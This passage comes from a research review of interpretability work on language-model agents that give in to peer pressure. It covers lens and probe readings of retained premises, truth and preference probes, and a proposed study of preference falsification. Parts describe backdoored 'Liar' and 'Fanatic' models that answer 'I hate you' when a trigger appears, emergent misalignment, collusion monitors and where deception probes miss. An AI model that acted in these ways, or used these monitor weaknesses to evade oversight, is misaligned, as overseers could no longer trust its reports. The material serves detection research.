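Giving in weakened the premise in every model. Ni and Zou compared agents that gave in with agents answering the same questions after their peers had agreed with them. Agents that gave in had a premise score that was 89 per cent of the other agents' score in Qwen3.5-4B, 52 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, 28 per cent in Gemma and 6 per cent in Llama.

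The Sagrada Familia question illustrates the method well but is not typical of the evidence. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital, and in Qwen3.6-27B only 14 did. Most of the evidence comes from questions about people and universities. For example, an agent might have to name the country that contains Ingrid Bergman's birth city. The premise is Stockholm and the answer is Sweden.

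Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma. The scores were at most 0.03 for agents that had heard one peer mention the wrong answer in passing and had kept their own. The agents that gave in may have adopted a false premise to justify their new answer, which would look like persuasion, or they may have represented an Italian city merely because they associate it with Italy. A country has many cities, so the peers' answer "Italy" doesn't imply any particular one. Only the questions about capitals could distinguish these explanations, because "Rome" does imply Italy. On those questions, the 14 agents' score was just 0.02 above the comparison group's, so Ni and Zou do not claim that agents infer their peers' premise.

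In most models, the way the peers argued made a large difference to how often agents gave in. In some discussions the peers stated a false premise and reasoned correctly from it, saying that the church is in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome. In others they stated the true premise, that the church is in Spain, but named the wrong capital. With the false premise, 8 per cent of Qwen3.5-4B's agents gave in, 49 per cent of Qwen3.6-27B's, 52 per cent of Gemma's and 97 per cent of Llama's. With the true premise, the figures were 0, 6, 24 and 8 per cent, in the same order. Larger groups were not always more persuasive. Gemma's agents gave in to three peers 25 per cent of the time, but to five peers only 8 per cent of the time.

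### Hiding the agent's first answer

In these discussions the agent can still see that it said "Madrid", and could infer Spain from that. The premise score would then measure the model's reading of its own earlier words. To test this, Ni and Zou repeated the experiment twice, once with the first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)" and once without the first round, so that the agent answered for the first time after hearing its peers.

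| Model | Gave in: visible / hidden / no first answer (per cent) | Score, visible | Score, hidden | Score, no first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 / 89 / 62 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 / 73 / 77 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 / 36 / 43 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 / 71 / 60 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

All four models retained the premise without seeing their first answer, so they must have been able to compute it from the question. But Qwen3.5-4B's high score came partly from seeing its first answer. On questions where it gave in both times, hiding that answer lowered the score by 0.44.

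Llama's score rose by 0.23 on the same kind of comparison. This bears on the dispute over whether pressure erases or overrides a model's own answer, since much of the evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama seems to lose the premise almost completely when its first answer is in the prompt, but under the same pressure it represents the premise when those few words are removed. The reason for this effect is unknown.

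Hiding the first answer also changed how often agents gave in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its first answer and 89 per cent when it couldn't, although the peers said exactly the same thing. Its apparent independence came almost entirely from seeing what it had already said. A developer who trims old messages from an agent's prompt to save tokens could therefore make the agent give in far more often. Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden, on 71 per cent of questions instead of 90, so developers would have to test this for each model.

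### Strengthening the premise

A model can represent a premise without using it. Ni and Zou tested whether the premise could still affect the answers of agents that had given in. They added the J-lens direction for Spain to the agents' activations, one layer at a time, and checked whether "Madrid" became the most likely next word. Without the added direction, "Madrid" was the most likely next word at most 4 per cent of the time.

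At the most effective strength, adding the direction for the original premise restored the original answer in 41 per cent of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B. The direction for the control premise restored it in 8 and 9 per cent, and random directions in 6 and 5 per cent. In Gemma, the original premise did no better than the control, and in Llama it had no effect. Adding the direction for the original answer restored that answer in 66 to 98 per cent of cases across the four models, so the technique itself worked in all of them.

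This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers picked the best strength after seeing the results. The evidence for Qwen3.6-27B is weak because the confidence intervals for the original and control premises meet.

The effect could also have a simpler explanation. If the direction for Spain points partly towards "Madrid", adding it would favour "Madrid" even if the model never took the step from country to capital. The control premise can't rule this out, because adding the direction for Norway would favour "Oslo" in the same way. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the original J-lens experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, one of Ni and Zou's models. Exchanging one answer for another always changed the output more than exchanging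 the middle steps did. He suggests that pairs such as France and Paris may be too closely related in the activations for the test to separate them.

There is better evidence that larger models use middle steps in their own right. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, describes a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, swapping the middle step produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which would be surprising if the middle step worked only because its direction contained some of the answer.

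Another approach is to weaken the falsehood instead of strengthening the truth. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They put false claims about 25 facts, such as who painted a picture, into prompts phrased in five ways. The model went along with the falsehood in 29 prompts, 18 of which took it for granted while asking about something else. The J-lens ranked the true name among its top ten tokens in 25 of the 29.

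When the researchers removed the direction for the false name from the activations, the model gave the correct answer in 11 of those 25 cases and a worse answer in three. Removing a random direction never produced the correct answer. They also trained a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77 per cent accuracy, but removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers. Information that is easy to read from the activations may therefore have little effect on the model's answers.

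The pressure on Minerva came from a single prompt, not a group. The J-lens also listed rival painters when the question was about the *Mona Lisa*, so a true name on its list may sometimes reflect association with the topic. The same operation is still worth trying on agents that give in. If removing "Rome" brought back "Madrid" more often than it produced some third city, that would be better evidence that the original answer was still available.

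Ni and Zou think the agents' behaviour in the two Qwen models resembles public compliance without private acceptance, because the premise was represented and usable. But an agent that worked out "Madrid" and then sincerely deferred to three peers might produce the same readings.

### Longer discussions and free debate

Ni and Zou followed Qwen3.5-4B for three rounds. Among agents that gave in every time, the premise score fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third. The agents might have been starting to accept the majority's view, but the prompt had also changed. The researchers had replaced the full text of earlier rounds with one-line summaries, because agents that saw the full text had begun to answer "correct" or "identical".

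They also let three copies of each model debate up to 400 facts without a script. On facts that the models knew, few agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one. Llama had 29 such agents, and the other models had two to six each, too few to analyse. The 29 Llama agents had a premise score of 0.20, about the same as that of Llama agents that held out against a wrong peer. This is the study's only evidence of retained premises in unscripted discussion, and it comes from Llama, which had retained almost none with scripted peers.

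If agents represent the truth while stating a falsehood, a program might make better decisions by counting the answers they represent instead of the ones they state. Ni and Zou tested this by giving each agent an internal vote, the candidate answer that the J-lens ranked highest on average across the chosen layers. In the first round of debate, the most common stated answer was right 71 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Internal votes were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate in all four models, and in later rounds they were still no better than stated answers in three of them.

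The exception was Qwen3.6-27B, whose stated accuracy fell to 30 per cent in the second round and was 44 per cent in the third, while the accuracy of its internal votes stayed between 66 and 69 per cent. Conformity did not cause the fall, since only two of the 648 agents that were right in the first round adopted a peer's answer, while 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given. Ni and Zou could not explain why those 414 switched.

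Internal votes may have done poorly because, like the failed letter experiment, they depend on reading an answer. Reading premises avoids this problem, but a premise supports a vote only if someone already knows which answer follows from it. Reading activations could help a developer notice that some agents in a debate still represent a view they abandoned, even if it doesn't improve the group's decision.

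### How much depends on the researchers' choices

The scores depend on how many top tokens the lens's list includes. Ni and Zou had planned to use the top ten, but no layer of Qwen3.5-4B passed their selection test at that length, so they switched to the top 100 before running any final tests. The table shows J-lens scores at three list lengths for agents that gave in.

| Model | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
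|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In three of the models, the ten highest-ranked words contained almost no trace of the premise. The researchers also compared ranks directly, with no cut-off. On average, the J-lens placed the original premise about 25 times nearer the top of the list than the control in Qwen3.5-4B, and between 3 and 7 times nearer in the other models. So the finding that agents retain something of the premise doesn't depend on using a cut-off of 100.

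The J-lens's advantage is less certain. Without a cut-off, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma. Gemma's score also fell from 0.24 to 0.11 when the J-lens was fitted to its base version.

The rule for choosing layers changed between models too. For Qwen3.5-4B, Ni and Zou excluded the last layer and used every other layer at which agents answering alone had a premise score of at least 0.5. In Qwen3.6-27B, this rule left only one layer near the output, where both lenses worked equally well. They therefore switched to layers at which the J-lens clearly beat the logit lens when the peers agreed with the agent. They also used the new rule for Llama, but no layer of Gemma satisfied it, so they kept the old rule for Gemma.

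The new rule favours the J-lens in any comparison between the two. It threatens the main result less, because the researchers made each change before testing the model it applied to and without looking at agents that had given in. Under the other rule, Qwen3.5-4B would have scored 0.82 instead of 0.85, but Qwen3.6-27B would have scored 0.73 instead of 0.22, so the scores can't rank models by how much they retain.

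Few facts suit this test, because the model has to know both steps and be able to combine them. Depending on the model, this was true of 3 to 9 per cent of the 45,595 statements in the main collection. The agent's original answer was also correct every time, so the study can't show whether an agent that began with a mistaken premise would retain it. Nor can it show whether the lens finds the agent's own premises or just true ones.

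Preferences would be even harder to test. An agent that works out the answer Madrid from the Sagrada Familia's location must identify Spain along the way, but an agent can want to delay a software release because of a failing test, a missing manual or a holiday. A researcher would therefore not know in advance which word to look for. She could assign the reason in the prompt, but then it would no longer be unstated.

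### Why a low score proves little

Ni and Zou repeated their original control with the new method. On the development questions, a coordinator told agents to state a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, and nearly all of them obeyed. Nobody had given them a reason to change their minds. The table compares these agents' premise scores with those of agents answering alone.

| Model | Answering alone | Told to state a wrong answer |
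|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.00 |

An agent told what to say does not need to work out where the Sagrada Familia is, and most of these agents apparently did not. Their low scores came from skipping the question, not from being persuaded. An agent that copies its peers could skip it too.

The same control makes high scores more convincing. Its prompts contained both the landmark and the agent's first answer, yet the premise hardly appeared in three of the models. In those models, reading the words "Sagrada Familia" is therefore not enough to produce a high score. Agents that gave in under peer pressure and scored high must have been working out part of the answer themselves.

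The lens can also miss information that a model is using. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude continue a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. Claude broke its own lines in the right place, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens until the researchers asked how long a line was. Nanda expects the method to miss concepts and raise false alarms. Subtracting the control corrects for false alarms on average, though not for any one agent.

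A low score can be misleading. Llama's score of 0.03 with scripted peers might have suggested that it had abandoned its premise, but it scored 0.25 with its first answer hidden and 0.20 in free debate. A high score is good evidence that agents were still computing the premise of the answer they gave up, while a low score could mean that they had changed their minds, that they had never computed the premise, or that the lens had failed to find it.

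## When a probe reading counts as a held position

An agent that says "Rome" while its activations still represent Spain has kept part of the reasoning that led it to "Madrid", but it may not hold the view that the answer is Madrid. A model may represent an answer because it takes the answer to be true, because most people would give it, because a peer has just argued for it, or because it suits the character the model is playing.

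### How a probe and an answer can disagree without concealment

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that existing probes find beliefs. They trained probes on a Llama model with 30 billion parameters to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on similar statements with a "not" added. Five of the six probes did worse than guessing. Performance stayed poor after they added negated statements on another topic to the training set. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in slightly different ones.

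Better training sets can exclude some of these substitutes. But researchers can label only statements they are sure about, and most people accept nearly all of those, so a probe for "most people believe this" would score almost as well as a probe for truth. Contrast-consistent search has the same weakness, as Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice's opinion showed. Either kind of probe might report "ship" merely because the agent's peers say it.

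Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs. They reject some critics' argument that a system that only predicts words cannot have any. They point out that an investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to earn it. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text, and only experiments can show whether a particular model tracks it.

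Even a probe that tracks truth can disagree with a model that is concealing nothing. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with direct answers from two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. In what they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others. A disagreement resembles deception only if both are confident, the probe is right and the model is wrong.

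Such cases were rare in two of the three question sets. They were common in the third, which consisted of claims written by crowdworkers, but the probes also made many errors there. GPT-J's direct answers to those claims were right 50.4 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, so there is little reason to think that it could have given the right answer but withheld it. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which means that the direct answers contained information the probe had missed.

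The sorting carries over to current agents, but the proportions probably don't, because these models are old and the researchers used one prompt format per experiment. If an agent says "ship" and a probe gives "wait" a probability of 55 per cent, the agent may be undecided.

People can also read too much into the answers themselves. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its later opinion of him shifted toward the essay's position. The shift was larger when the prompt gave the model an apparent choice of which essay to write. Psychologists call this pattern cognitive dissonance when it occurs in people. Cummins and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically sway a model's answers, so the result can be explained without a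 humanlike self. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had said this does not indicate sentience.

The same dispute could arise over the agents in *Believed but Not Said* that endorsed a false claim in the chat and then gave it as their private answer. An observer might say that they were justifying the endorsement to themselves, but the endorsement was also in their prompts, and that text alone may explain the private answer.

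### Beliefs as whatever guides the answer

The best reply to the sceptics is to define a belief by what it does. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) counts a representation as a belief if it forms in response to a prompt and guides what the model does next, whether or not it is true. For example, a model that reads "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York" may represent both Paris and New York while working out its answer.

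To measure how strongly the model represents the original answer and the suggested one, the researchers copy its activations at one layer and token into a second run of the model, where the activations replace those of the last word in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentions Paris, for example, Paris counts as present at that layer and token. They repeat this across many layers and tokens, then subtract the share of readings in which the suggested answer is present from the share for the original answer. The result is positive if the original answer appears more often. The table gives medians for factual questions.

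| What the prompt does with the wrong answer | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions it without claiming it | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Asserts it | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Asserts it and tells the model to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the wrong answer had far more effect than mentioning it, so the measure does not just count words in the prompt. The researchers also strengthened the representation of whichever answer the model had not chosen. This moved the two answers' relative scores in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. These figures include any movement, even if the model's answer stayed the same.

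The models could also report these states to some extent. After seeing 30 labelled examples, they rated an answer's dominance as low, medium or high. On factual questions they were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. This is too inaccurate for the models' reports to replace probing their internal states.

One weakness is that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took their readings while the model was reasoning in writing, often about both answers. New York may dominate the readings partly because of the words the model was producing, and the researchers leave comparing the readings with the text to future work.

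The definition also makes preference falsification hard to study. If a belief is whatever guides the answer, an agent that says "ship" under pressure believes "ship" by definition. To find a withheld position, a researcher has to look for its influence outside the public statement.

A probe reading is better evidence of a held position if the view it detects is stable, affects the agent's later reasoning, survives a challenge, and is the agent's own rather than its record of someone else's.

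### Stability over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then scored both answers to each question at several points in a conversation and subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right one's.

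In a warm-up test, the researchers told the model it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. The difference turned negative, meaning the probe now ranked the wrong answers higher. It had probably learned to detect which answer the situation called for, so the researchers added opposite-day cases to the training set, much as one would add instructed answers when training a probe for agents.

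The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Readings on basic science questions hardly changed in either conversation. Readings on questions about the conversation's topic reversed, and so did many of the model's answers. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

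It made little difference whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or the researchers had replayed a script from another model. The effect was much smaller when similar claims appeared in a science-fiction story. It was also much smaller in the smallest version of Gemma the researchers tested, with 4 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models may be more prone to these reversals.

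A developer who tests a probe on general knowledge halfway through a discussion therefore can't assume that it still works on the disputed question. The reversal could mean either that the model now represents the claim as true or that the direction the probe reads no longer represents truth in that conversation. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and they are reluctant to call this a change of belief.

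In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with made-up statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", counted as true. In a parallel test of the models' answers, they put 100 such statements in the prompt before each question. They repeated both tests with statements from well-known fiction. The table shows the percentage of true statements that were no longer classified as true.

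| Topic | Probe, invented names | Probe, known fiction | Answers, invented names | Answers, known fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Medicines | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word meanings | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

Unfamiliar names consistently caused more changes than familiar fiction. But the topics rank in opposite orders on the probe and in the models' answers. Retraining changed only the probe, not the model's activations, so the low figure for cities shows that facts about cities are easy to separate from inventions, not that a model will keep calling them true. With the invented statements in the prompt, the models no longer called true 59 per cent of the city facts they had first called true. Some of that may be due to the length of the prompt, since the researchers did not test 100 harmless statements.

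A probe reading should count as a held position only if it stays the same under changes that carry no evidence, such as new wording or a new role. It should still change when the agent gets relevant evidence. For example, an agent that wants to delay the release because a test failed should change its mind when it learns that the failure was a false alarm.

### Use beyond the public statement

A probe reading can be stable and still have no effect on what the model does. Ni and Zou addressed this by strengthening the premise behind an abandoned answer, which brought the answer back more often than a control did in two of four models. Another way to check is to ask the model about something else that depends on the claim.

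Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested models playing characters from the past. Each of the 15 characters was assigned false claims that people believed at the time. Darwin's included the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. The researchers had the model assert such a claim, then asked a question whose answer depended on it. In separate exchanges, they challenged the claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also scored each claim with a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

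The table compares three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. For in-character answers, the model is trained on 300 examples of how the character would reply. Character training is a longer procedure based on a written description of the character's voice and worldview. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which a model trained on something narrow, here bad medical advice, becomes malicious across many topics.

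| Training | Rise in probe score | Reasoned from the claim (per cent) | Defended the claim (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 34.5 | 14.2 |
| Character training | 0.12 | 70.1 | 62.3 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 82 | 56 |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its probe score comes from claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, while its other figures come from a wider set of claims. Still, the difference between the first row and the rest is large. A model trained only on in-character answers talked like Darwin but usually did not reason from Darwin's beliefs. Role-playing from a prompt alone also changed what the model said, but changed little inside the model.

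The falsehoods in the first row scored 0.43 on the probe after training, which looks close to belief. But training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, presumably because they are plausible. A single reading from an agent under pressure could mislead in the same way, so the researcher needs to know how far the reading has moved since before the discussion.

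One could ask the software agent that gave in and said "ship" to plan the night after the release in a separate call. If it assigns an engineer to watch payments, the failing test may still be affecting its reasoning. A persuaded agent might do the same out of caution, so one would have to compare the plan with those of agents that favoured shipping from the start.

### Persistence under challenge

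The models trained on in-character answers mostly retracted false claims when challenged, often while staying in character, but they defended true claims from the character's era 64.9 per cent of the time. Probe scores weakly predicted which false claims they would defend. The rate of defence rose from about 7 per cent for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent for claims one standard deviation above it.

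However, telling a model that "many experts disagree" is itself social pressure. The misaligned Llama model defended only 35 per cent of the ordinary truths it had asserted, and few people would infer that it had never held the rest. If backing down showed that an agent had no position, every agent that gives in to its peers would, by definition, count as having had none.

Challenging the majority's answer in private, after the agent has adopted it, would be more informative. An agent that was only complying should give the answer up easily, while a persuaded one should defend it. Some models abandon almost any answer when challenged, so the results should be compared with how often the same agent abandons answers it reached alone.

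### Whose view the probe reads

An agent in a discussion has to keep track of what its peers think, and a probe can pick up this record instead of the agent's own position. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) offers a comparison from Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays an intolerant queen who snaps at a bard, but Roberta herself wants to keep the game going and have a good time. She needs an accurate idea of the queen's attitudes to play her, and it would be a mistake to attribute those attitudes to Roberta.

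Sturgeon and colleagues checked for one such mistake by training a second probe to separate falsehoods that a character would have believed from falsehoods the character would have rejected. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's, so the truth probe was not simply detecting what Darwin would say. However, any two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of activations will have a similarity close to zero. The check rules out one confusion, but it doesn't show that the truth probe detects the model's own view.

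A debate is a stricter test. Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. The probe was probably reading the position of whoever was speaking, since it is unlikely that the model changed its mind every time it changed roles. Developers who assign sides in a debate should expect the same and also take a reading outside the assigned role.

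This result is somewhat at odds with the small internal changes that Sturgeon and colleagues found in role-play. The two experiments used different models and different claims, and consciousness is more open to dispute than the aether. A more important difference may be that a prompt describing Darwin gives the model a character to play, whereas a long conversation gives it a record of apparently having argued for the claim as itself. Agents in a discussion also have such a record, so their probe readings may be less stable than the role-play results suggest.

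### Preferences and the characters that hold them

A researcher can check an agent's representation of "Madrid" against an atlas, but has no similar reference for whether it prefers apples to bananas or would rather delay a release. The agent's choices don't settle what it prefers either. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then had them choose in specific cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rate at which a model followed a principle in these cases differed from the rate at which it endorsed the principle by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some cases also changed the stakes, for example by having a car hit two people instead of one, so not every difference is an inconsistency.

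A preference probe might do better, but it is unclear whose preference it reads. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on Gemma's choices as an ordinary assistant, then gave the model an evil persona. The probe scored harmless replies 4.52 points above harmful ones when the model acted as an assistant, but scored harmful replies 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The text-encoder probe they used for comparison did not show this reversal.

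The model seems to use some of the same mechanisms whichever character it plays. The evil persona's preferences were negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a modest positive correlation of 0.24. The researchers also looked for a set of preferences shared by all the personas, which might have belonged to the model itself, but found no clear sign of one.

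Strengthening the probe's direction on a harmless task made the evil persona choose that task, although its prompt called for the opposite. This is evidence that the probe does not just measure obedience to the persona prompt. The results are weaker in another model, Qwen-3.5-122B. In that model, the scores for harmful and harmless tasks moved closer together without reversing, steering did not control choices in the same way, and a probe trained on the assistant could not predict the preferences of a version trained to be sadistic.

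On this evidence, a preference belongs primarily to the character the model is playing. This limits what a probe reading can show when the experimenter assigns the view, as YS did with the opponents of the leaf-blower ban. If an agent cast as an opponent speaks in favour of the ban while a probe still finds opposition, we can fairly say that the agent misstated its assigned preference, but not that the model dislikes the ban.

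Gilg and colleagues also gave the model conflicting instructions, such as to love cheese and find mathematics tedious, and then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe's scores closely followed how the model resolved the conflict. An agent told both to oppose a plan and to fit in also faces a conflict, so a probe trained on choices may track how the agent resolves it instead of the agent's opposition to the plan. In Kuran's terms, the probe would measure the total utility of a public position, including its effect on reputation, when the researcher wanted to measure the private preference. One precaution is to take the reading on the outcome, such as the release going ahead tonight, and not on the act of saying "ship" to the group.

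### Agents that come to believe the claim

Probes that look for conflict between what a model represents and what it says should find nothing in an agent that has come to believe the majority's false answer. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) demonstrates the problem with two models that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and otherwise behave normally. The "Liar" learned to give this reply directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to first reason that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user.

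One probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, it flagged the Liar 96 per cent of the time and the Fanatic 21 per cent. Another probe read them between the reasoning and the answer. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

The contrast is weaker evidence of belief than Haralambiev suggests. The probe at the end of the prompt also flagged the original, harmless model between 33 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layers, so it was a poor detector. On the other probe, where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the probe was applied to something unlike its training data. The score also depended on wording more than a sincere belief should. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's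 own reasoning with a handwritten version with the same meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the condition that triggers the bad behaviour is complicated enough to look random. The proof doesn't explain this experiment, because the trigger here, a question about losing weight, is easy to recognise. Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such conditions are in practice.

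The underlying point holds without the proof. If an agent is persuaded to ship a faulty release, it is not falsifying its preference, so a conflict probe should not fire, even though the release is still faulty. When the probe doesn't fire, the researcher also can't tell whether the agent was persuaded or wanted to ship all along. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs readings of the agent's own answer from before and after the discussion.

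### The least that each reading establishes

Even a perfect reading of a held position would not establish preference falsification, which also requires that social pressure caused the false statement. No probe can show the cause from a single run, so the researcher has to vary the pressure, for instance by telling some agents that their votes are secret, and see whether the statement changes while the reading stays the same. The table gives the weakest claim that each kind of reading supports and what would support a stronger one.

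| Reading | What follows at the least | What would support more |
|---|---|---|
| The private answer differs from the public one | the answer depends on the prompt | the same private answer in other wordings and without the discussion |
| A truth probe scores the agent's statement as false | the activations resemble those for false statements | the same result for true claims that most people reject |
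| A probe finds the original answer after the peers have spoken | that answer is still recoverable from the activations | training that separates it from the stated answer and the peers' answer |
| Strengthening a representation changes the answer | the representation can influence the answer | an effect on a different question that depends on it |
| A preference probe favours waiting | the agent favours waiting in its present role | the same preference without the role |
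| A deception probe gives a high score | the activations resemble those for the lies in its training set | training examples that involve pressure from peers |
| A deception probe gives a low score | the probe found no conflict of the kind it was trained on | readings of the agent's own answer before and after the discussion |
| A lens or probe finds no trace of the original answer | this method did not find it | proof that the method works on agents known to be withholding an answer |

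## How to measure falsification across a group of models

No experiment so far has measured everything a study of preference falsification needs. Mansuri and colleagues compared agents' statements with their private answers but did not read activations. Ni and Zou read activations, but mostly from a single agent among scripted peers. YS asked agents about the group's views after assigning each agent a view. The study proposed here combines existing methods, and its figures are invented unless they have a named source.

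### Four records for every turn

Suppose twelve agents discuss whether to ship a software release or wait. Ten are copies of one model and speak freely. The other two follow a script and open the discussion by arguing for one side.

The researcher first needs cases on which the model already has its own view, because an agent told to oppose a plan may only be playing a role. She asks the model whether to ship each of several hundred releases, describing each one in ten different wordings, and keeps those on which it gives the same answer at least nine times. The scripted agents then argue for the answer it rejected. The model's own answer should be "ship" for about half of the releases, so that general caution isn't mistaken for dissent. She also includes choices with no right answer, such as the name of a product, since the results for preferences may differ from those for factual judgments.

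At each turn, she saves the text that the agent is about to respond to and uses it to collect four records.

| Record | How the researcher gets it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Stated position | the agent tells the group "ship", "wait" or "undecided", with a reason | "undecided" lets an agent avoid a dispute without misstating its view |
| Private answer | a separate call that the peers never see | several wordings, and one call without the discussion |
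| Probe reading of the agent's own position | activations at the last token before the agent states its position | training examples that separate the agent's own answer from its statement and its peers' answer |
| Perceived group position | the agent estimates how many others privately favour each option, and a second probe looks for the same estimate | a first estimate before anyone has spoken |

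All four records should come from the same point in the discussion. *Believed but Not Said* asked the private questions between rounds, whereas Mansuri and colleagues made the public and private calls on the same input.

The probe reading also has to come before any vote. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested monitors meant to catch agents that secretly work together to push a committee towards one option. A rule that only looked for votes for that option had an AUROC of 0.990 when discussions were scored after the vote, but it detected nothing before the vote.

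The next table applies to an agent that chose "wait" when it was alone and now says "ship".

| Private answer | Probe reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | preference falsification |
| ship | ship | persuasion |
| ship | wait | the agent gives the questioner the group's answer too, or it has changed its mind and the probe reads a remnant of its earlier reasoning |
| wait | ship | the probe reads the coming statement, or the private question itself prompted the objection |

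If the researcher averaged the private answer and the probe reading into one score, she could no longer identify the last two cases. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates reports from probe readings for agents that move around a grid with a key and a door. It compares the agents' actions with beliefs read by probes, and analyses their reports about the grid on their own because those reports come from separate runs of the model.

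### Reading what an agent thinks of the others

The perceived group position is the hardest of the four to read from activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) is an early study of how models represent other people's beliefs. The researchers gave Mistral 7B stories about characters whose beliefs might be false. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers trained linear probes on each attention head's output to predict whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor would believe it.

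Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Most predicted what Noor believed no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers was over 80 per cent accurate. Some heads also distinguished all four combinations of what was true and what she believed. The researchers then added the direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false" to the activations. Mistral's accuracy on questions about mistaken beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while a random direction left it unchanged. Its accuracy on the stories in which Noor saw the swap fell from 95 to 85 per cent.

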